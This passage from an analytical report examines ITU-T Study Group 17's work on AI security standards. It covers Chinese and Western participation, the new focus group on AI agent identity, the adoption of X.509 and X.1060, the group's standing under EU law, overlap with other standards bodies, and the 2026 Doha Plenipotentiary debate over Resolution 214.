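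He said that when he became chair, China asked him to promote SG17 in the West because it needed evidence that it was making global standards. This could mean that China wants others to take part in the drafting. It could also mean that Chinese members want Western names on a process in which they do much of the writing, because the resulting standards would then be easier to promote abroad. The first explanation is more plausible if Western members start to write and change texts, and the second is more plausible if they mostly attend.

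So far the evidence is mixed. By December 2025 Thales, Cognizant, Amazon and the American security company Zscaler had joined as Sector Members, and by June 2026 SG17 had gained 13 new ITU-T members since the 2024 assembly. Yet American contributions rose from 2.5 to 4 and then fell to 1, while British contributions more than tripled. In August 2026 the United Kingdom, Amazon and Cisco filed a revision of a draft based on the Open Cybersecurity Schema Framework, a common format for security data. Russia had filed a paper on "critical issues" in that draft the day before, much as it had with STIX. Western companies are beginning to write texts, but the clearest examples are outside Question 16/17.

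### The focus group and Chongqing

In June 2026 SG17 set up a focus group on trust and identity for people and AI agents. A focus group is open to outside specialists and does preparatory work for a study group. This one will produce common terminology, reference architectures and a roadmap for possible standards, according to CADE's *ITU launches focus group on trust and identity for autonomous AI agents*. Exovera considered documents of this kind the most likely to shape later standards.

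The ITU's June summary names Debora Comparin of the French company Thales as chair and Liangliang Zhang of Huawei as vice-chair. CADE names Comparin and Amir Banifatemi as co-chairs, so the leadership may have changed after the meeting. Either way, a representative of a Western company leads the group, and no Chinese member controls it. The first meeting was scheduled for Paris in November 2026 and the second for Geneva in January 2027.

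SG17 held its second content week in Chongqing, China, from 7 to 11 September 2026. The ITU (2026) lists 137 contributions. Taddei helped organise a workshop there on standards for secure AI agents. Question 16/17 was due to review drafts that SG17 might complete in January. Remote participation was possible, but attending in person was cheaper for Chinese members than for most others.

Decisions made at these content weeks can be hard to change later. When the full group met in June, members reopened half of the spring content week's outcomes but modified only 10%. A government that skips a content week may therefore lose influence over the text. SG17 also meets outside China. The spring week was in Geneva, and other sessions planned for 2026 were in Seoul, New York and Takamatsu, Japan.

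### The American case

The US government has been much more critical than Taddei. In *America's AI Action Plan*, published in July 2025, the White House listed the ITU among international bodies that had proposed AI frameworks or strategies. It said too many of these efforts favoured burdensome regulation or vague codes of conduct, or had been influenced by Chinese companies trying to shape standards for facial recognition and surveillance. The plan called on American officials to use their position in diplomatic and standards bodies to counter authoritarian influence.

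The complaint about facial recognition fits the proposals that Chinese companies made in Study Group 16 between 2019 and 2021, but it fits SG17's recent programme poorly. None of the 18 projects that Question 16/17 gained in June 2026 has facial recognition or surveillance in its title. A draft on face images for autonomous vehicles, which SG17 determined that month, is about making people harder to identify. The White House didn't specify which of the bodies it meant.

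Its broader concern about Chinese influence is easier to apply to SG17, where Chinese members submit about a third of all contributions and play a leading role in drafting AI texts. The American government can veto a text under TAP, but it can't use the veto to write a better one. Almost a year after the White House called for a stronger American role, SG17 attributed one of its 221 contributions to the United States.

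## Whether the standards are used, and what the ITU replies

The second main criticism of SG17 is that few organisations use its standards, in which case Chinese influence over them would matter less. In the TelecomTV interview, Patrick Donegan, principal analyst at the consultancy HardenStance, told Taddei that many people in telecoms wondered what the ITU had ever done for security. He said the ITU had been the centre of telecoms standards when both men began their careers. Since then, the IETF had become enormously important for the internet, and 3GPP for mobile networks, whose standards it writes.

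Taddei first named X.509, the standard for digital certificates. Donegan accepted the example but said it was decades old and that he wasn't aware of much from recent years. Taddei then described X.1060, a Recommendation on organising a company's cyber defence. Donegan said he had not heard of anyone adopting it in more than ten years of covering cybersecurity, and asked whether anybody even cared.

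Donegan was reporting his own experience rather than survey results. But he had little reason to exaggerate, since he was a friendly interviewer who ended by praising Taddei's advocacy. His doubts were about the ITU's earlier security work, and he called ETSI and the ITU two of the foremost standards organisations on AI security.

Figures on how widely the standards are used are hard to find. Anyone can download most Recommendations for free and apply them without telling the ITU. Exovera complained of a "systemic lack of transparency" in international standards organisations, which made any trend difficult to measure. It also found that Chinese officials judge success largely by numbers, such as posts held, votes cast and standards led. None of the measures it lists covers use of the resulting standards. Similarly, the ITU Secretary-General's *Report on PP Resolution 214 (Bucharest, 2022)*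 (2026) counts more than 470 AI standards and related publications, published or in development, but gives no figure for their use.

The criticism that companies don't use SG17's standards is mostly premature for AI security, because governments have yet to approve X.2211 and many of Question 16/17's projects are less than a year old. The available evidence on adoption comes from SG17's older work and from the reasons companies have to follow its competitors.

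### Why companies follow other bodies' documents

Companies usually adopt a security standard because a law, a customer or an auditor gives them a reason to. NIST's frameworks are voluntary for private companies, but the US government, a very large customer, has adopted some of them itself. In 2017 President Trump ordered federal agencies to use NIST's Cybersecurity Framework to manage their risks, which gives companies that want to supply those agencies a reason to know it.

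NIST's AI guidance is also written into state law. The Texas AI law that took effect in January 2026 names NIST's profile for generative AI, and a company accused of breaking the law can cite its compliance with that profile as part of its defence. The law also accepts other recognised risk management frameworks, so an ITU framework could in principle qualify, but the company would have to argue that it was recognised.

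This advantage has little to do with freedom from politics. The White House criticised the ITU and, in the same plan, told NIST to remove references to misinformation, diversity and climate change from its AI Risk Management Framework. The US government can change a NIST document on its own, which no government can do to an ITU Recommendation. American companies still use NIST's guidance because their customers and regulators do.

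In December 2023, ISO and the IEC published ISO/IEC 42001, which sets requirements for managing AI within an organisation. An independent auditor can certify that a company meets them, and the company can show the certificate to customers. Amazon's cloud business and the AI developer Anthropic have both obtained one. The certificate doesn't prove that a particular model can resist attack. ISO/IEC 27090 is closer to X.2211 in subject, but it offers guidance on threats and countermeasures, with no requirements for auditors to check. X.2211 does contain requirements, which could make it more useful for contracts or testing if governments approve it.

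### The ITU's standing in European law

European law gives standards bodies other than the ITU their clearest advantage. The EU's AI Act sets requirements for high-risk AI systems, including for cybersecurity. A provider that follows a harmonised standard gets a presumption of conformity, which means authorities assume its system meets the legal requirements the standard covers. Otherwise, the provider has to show compliance another way.

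The EU's Regulation 1025/2012 recognises the ITU as an international standardisation body, alongside ISO and the IEC, so a Recommendation can count as an international standard. But a harmonised standard must be a European standard that CEN, CENELEC or ETSI adopted at the European Commission's request. It gives a presumption of conformity only after the Commission cites it in the EU's Official Journal. Even a good, relevant SG17 text would therefore give no presumption of conformity until a European organisation adopted it through this procedure.

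The same rule applies to ISO and the IEC, but they have an easier route because CEN and CENELEC have long-standing agreements with them to develop and adopt standards together. JTC 21 can also draw on the work of the joint ISO/IEC committee on AI. European engineers who want their work to count under the AI Act therefore have good reason to spend their time in JTC 21 or ISO/IEC before they consider SG17.

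JTC 21 has been slow to supply the standards. The Commission asked CEN and CENELEC for them in 2023, and they missed the original deadline of April 2025. In November 2025 the Commission proposed postponing the Act's rules for high-risk systems from August 2026 to no later than December 2027 for some systems and August 2028 for others. The delay gave other bodies time to publish first, but their documents gained no legal force from it. A company preparing for the Act still has to wait for JTC 21's text or risk doing the work twice.

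National standards bodies must adopt ETSI's European Standard on AI security as a national standard and withdraw any national standards that conflict with it. It isn't a harmonised standard under the AI Act, because the Commission sent its request for those to CEN and CENELEC. The text was developed from a British government code of practice, and Taddei acknowledged that ETSI had benefited a lot from the United Kingdom's support.

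### X.509 and web security

X.509 defines the format of the certificates that secure websites send to browsers. Each certificate links the site's name to a cryptographic key and carries the signature of an organisation the browser trusts, so the browser can check that it is dealing with the real site. Taddei also pointed out that network operators use X.509 certificates to secure internet routing, and that the EU had chosen the standard for work under its Cyber Resilience Act, which sets security rules for digital products. SG17 members were working with ETSI on that.

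X.509 is one of the most widely used security standards in the world, so the ITU has contributed to security. It is weaker evidence about SG17 today, because the ITU's predecessor committee published the first version in 1988, before SG17 existed. SG17 now maintains the standard, but other organisations did much of the work that made it usable on the web. The IETF later wrote the rules for using X.509 on the internet, and browser makers and certificate issuers agreed on further requirements among themselves.

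An SG17 text on AI could succeed in the same way if a body closer to the developers adopted it. Taddei suggested that AI agents would need certificates to prove their identity and that X.509 could supply them. That is plausible, since companies already have the software and staff to manage such certificates. But it supports SG17's work on agents' identity more than its general AI security requirements, for which SG17 has no comparable standard already in use.

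### X.1060 in Japan and Africa

Taddei's more recent example, X.1060, began at the security company Symantec, where he worked before Broadcom bought the business. Symantec's customers each defined a security operations centre differently, so the company offered its own approach to SG17. Japanese companies were also developing one. According to Taddei, a rapporteur from the Japanese company NEC noticed the overlap, and the two approaches turned out to be almost identical.

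X.1060 describes how to create, run and assess a "cyber defence centre", a unit that coordinates an organisation's security. It includes a catalogue of 64 services, from which a security manager can choose the ones the organisation needs. Taddei argues that with a common catalogue, a government or region could find out before a large attack which services each organisation already had, without translating between dozens of private vocabularies.

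Taddei told Donegan that he was thinking too much about the Western world, and that Japan had translated X.1060 and deployed it on a large scale. Japan's Telecommunication Technology Committee, a national standards body, did issue a Japanese version as JT-X1060, and ISOG-J, an association of Japanese security providers, based the 2023 edition of its handbook for security teams on X.1060. These documents show that Japanese specialists take the standard seriously, but not how many companies have reorganised their security around it. Japan is also the easiest case for Taddei to cite, because Japanese companies helped write the standard.

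The African claim is harder to assess. Taddei said that SG17 could measure "with some certainty" that 30% of African countries had started to adopt X.1060. That is about 16 countries, but he didn't name them or explain the measurement. Starting to adopt it could mean anything from holding a training course to using it to run a national centre. Taddei helped create X.1060, so he isn't a neutral judge of its success. A list of the countries, with the national document or centre in each, would be much better evidence than a percentage.

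Taddei did give a believable reason for the difference between regions. Western companies already have security centres, with staff and contracts built around older methods, and changing them is expensive. A country building its first centre avoids that expense and benefits from a ready-made plan. The Recommendations also have the advantage of being free, while most ISO and IEC standards are for sale. Taddei also mentioned Nordic service providers that used X.1060, but he didn't name any.

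Promotion helped too. Taddei said Japan had paid its national computer emergency team to promote X.1060 in Africa and the Arab countries. The ITU also trains people in developing countries, and says one Japanese-funded project on AI technology and standards trained 253 participants from 16 countries in 2025. If China paid for similar promotion of its members' texts, critics would probably call it a geopolitical campaign. Japan's example suggests that state money can help a useful standard reach countries that need it, and can also extend the paying state's influence.

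If Taddei is right about developing countries, low use of SG17's standards in Europe and the United States is a poor measure of the group's importance. The first criticism would also be more serious for developing countries, because they would be relying on texts that Chinese and Korean members largely wrote while Western companies followed other standards.

### Duplication

Donegan asked why telecoms bodies were so prominent in AI security when most leading AI companies had little to do with telecoms. Taddei replied that operators had needed AI to automate their networks, so the industry began to standardise it early. This explains how the work started, but not why an AI developer outside telecoms should prefer a Recommendation. However, Taddei said Google had begun proposing work items and had given SG17 its AI security framework.

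After generative AI and AI agents appeared, members of many standards bodies proposed work on them at once. Taddei acknowledged "a lot of tension" between standards organisations, some of which had started similar or overlapping projects. SG17 was responding by sending liaison statements (formal letters between standards bodies) and attending some of the other bodies' meetings. It had also written "carve-outs" into its AI strategy, leaving some subjects to organisations better placed to handle them. Taddei thought the solution with ETSI might be a common text.

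SG17 left some work to others but kept the basic security requirements for AI systems, which ETSI's standard also covers. It isn't obvious that SG17 was the one duplicating work, because Korean members proposed X.2211 more than two years before ETSI published its standard. But ETSI finished first, and with a common text, companies would not have had to compare two sets of requirements.

Work within the ITU may overlap as well. According to the ITU, Study Group 13 works on collaboration and communication between AI agents, while SG17 works on their identity and on frameworks for trust. Study Group 21 has a standard on embodied AI, and SG17 has projects on the security of robots. Security is distinct enough to justify separate work, but an engineer building an agent may have to follow several groups to find all the relevant texts.

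The ITU's broader reply is that it cooperates with ISO and the IEC. With the engineering association IEEE, the three maintain a database of more than 800 AI standards and technical publications. A joint project on media authenticity has produced two papers on standards for detecting deepfakes. The organisations also hold an annual AI standards summit, and the second, in December 2025, adopted a joint declaration, the Seoul Statement. The database makes duplicates easier to find, but none of these measures gives one body the power to stop another's project. The deepfake papers are better evidence of cooperation, because people from different organisations had to agree on their content.

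The Internet Society, a non-profit organisation that supports the IETF and is itself an ITU-T member, wants narrower limits on the ITU's work. Its *Background Paper on ITU Plenipotentiary 2026* (August 2026) supports ITU studies of AI that stay within the ITU's technical remit and are coordinated with work elsewhere instead of duplicating it. The Internet Society also opposed making cybersecurity a thematic priority in the ITU's strategic plan. It prefers bodies like the IETF for internet protocols because anyone can take part without paying for membership.

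The Internet Society has an interest in protecting the IETF's territory, and its position gives no example of duplicated AI work. Taddei would probably agree with the principle, since he too spoke of coordinating and leaving subjects to others. They are more likely to disagree about how far the remit extends. Protecting AI in a mobile network is plainly a telecoms matter. SG17's work on language models that retrieve documents before answering is harder to justify, unless the remit covers information technology in general, as many governments believe it does.

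### The Doha conference

Governments had a chance to change the ITU's mandate on AI at its Plenipotentiary Conference, the ITU's highest decision-making body, which met in Doha from 9 to 27 November 2026. Only Member States could vote. Companies and organisations such as the Internet Society attended as observers.

Much of the discussion of AI concerned Resolution 214, *Artificial intelligence technologies and telecommunications/information and communication technologies*, which the previous conference adopted in 2022. Six proposals to amend it came from the United States, Australia, the African Telecommunications Union, the European conference CEPT, the Arab States, and China, India and Viet Nam jointly. CircleID's *Maintaining the ITU “Artificial Intelligence” Resolution*, an opinion piece by the consultant Anthony Rutkowski, describes all but the American proposal as modest.

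The United States wanted to replace "artificial intelligence" with "super intelligence", remove references to shared concerns, and prohibit ITU work that supported AI governance, regulation or ethics. Its earlier position was very different. The 2022 resolution was based on proposals from the United States, Canada and Europe. In 2024, Australia, Canada and the United States proposed a new resolution on ITU-T's AI standards, with a State Department official as the contact (ITU, 2024).

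The American proposal didn't directly target technical security standards. But many of SG17's AI drafts follow TAP, so a government could have cited the ban when opposing them. The United States made the most drastic known attempt in Doha to change the ITU's AI mandate, while China joined India in a more limited proposal.

Governments also re-elected Doreen Bogdan-Martin, an American, as Secretary-General on 12 November, according to the ITU's *Press Releases, Media Advisories and Statements* (2026). Her nationality is no better evidence that the United States controls standards than Zhao's was that China did.

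At the end of the conference, the ITU announced a consensus on AI. CircleID's *ITU Sets Four-Year Priorities for Network Resilience, Connectivity and AI Standards* reports that 179 of the 194 member states attended, that 158 signed the Final Acts, and that the agreed priorities include AI standards for security. The fuller wording in Gibson (2026), *Governments strengthen global cooperation on digital technologies*, is less specific. Governments agreed to promote the secure and interoperable use of AI, and to support international AI standards that make communications technology more efficient and resilient. SG17 can cite this as support for its work, but it isn't a clear instruction to write AI security standards.

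The wording also doesn't show what happened to the American proposal, because governments could have agreed to support technical standards whether or not they also restricted work on governance, regulation and ethics. The ITU posted the provisional Final Acts on 27 November, but only authorised users can open them, so outsiders can't yet check what Resolution 214 now requires or whether governments made cybersecurity a priority in the strategic plan.
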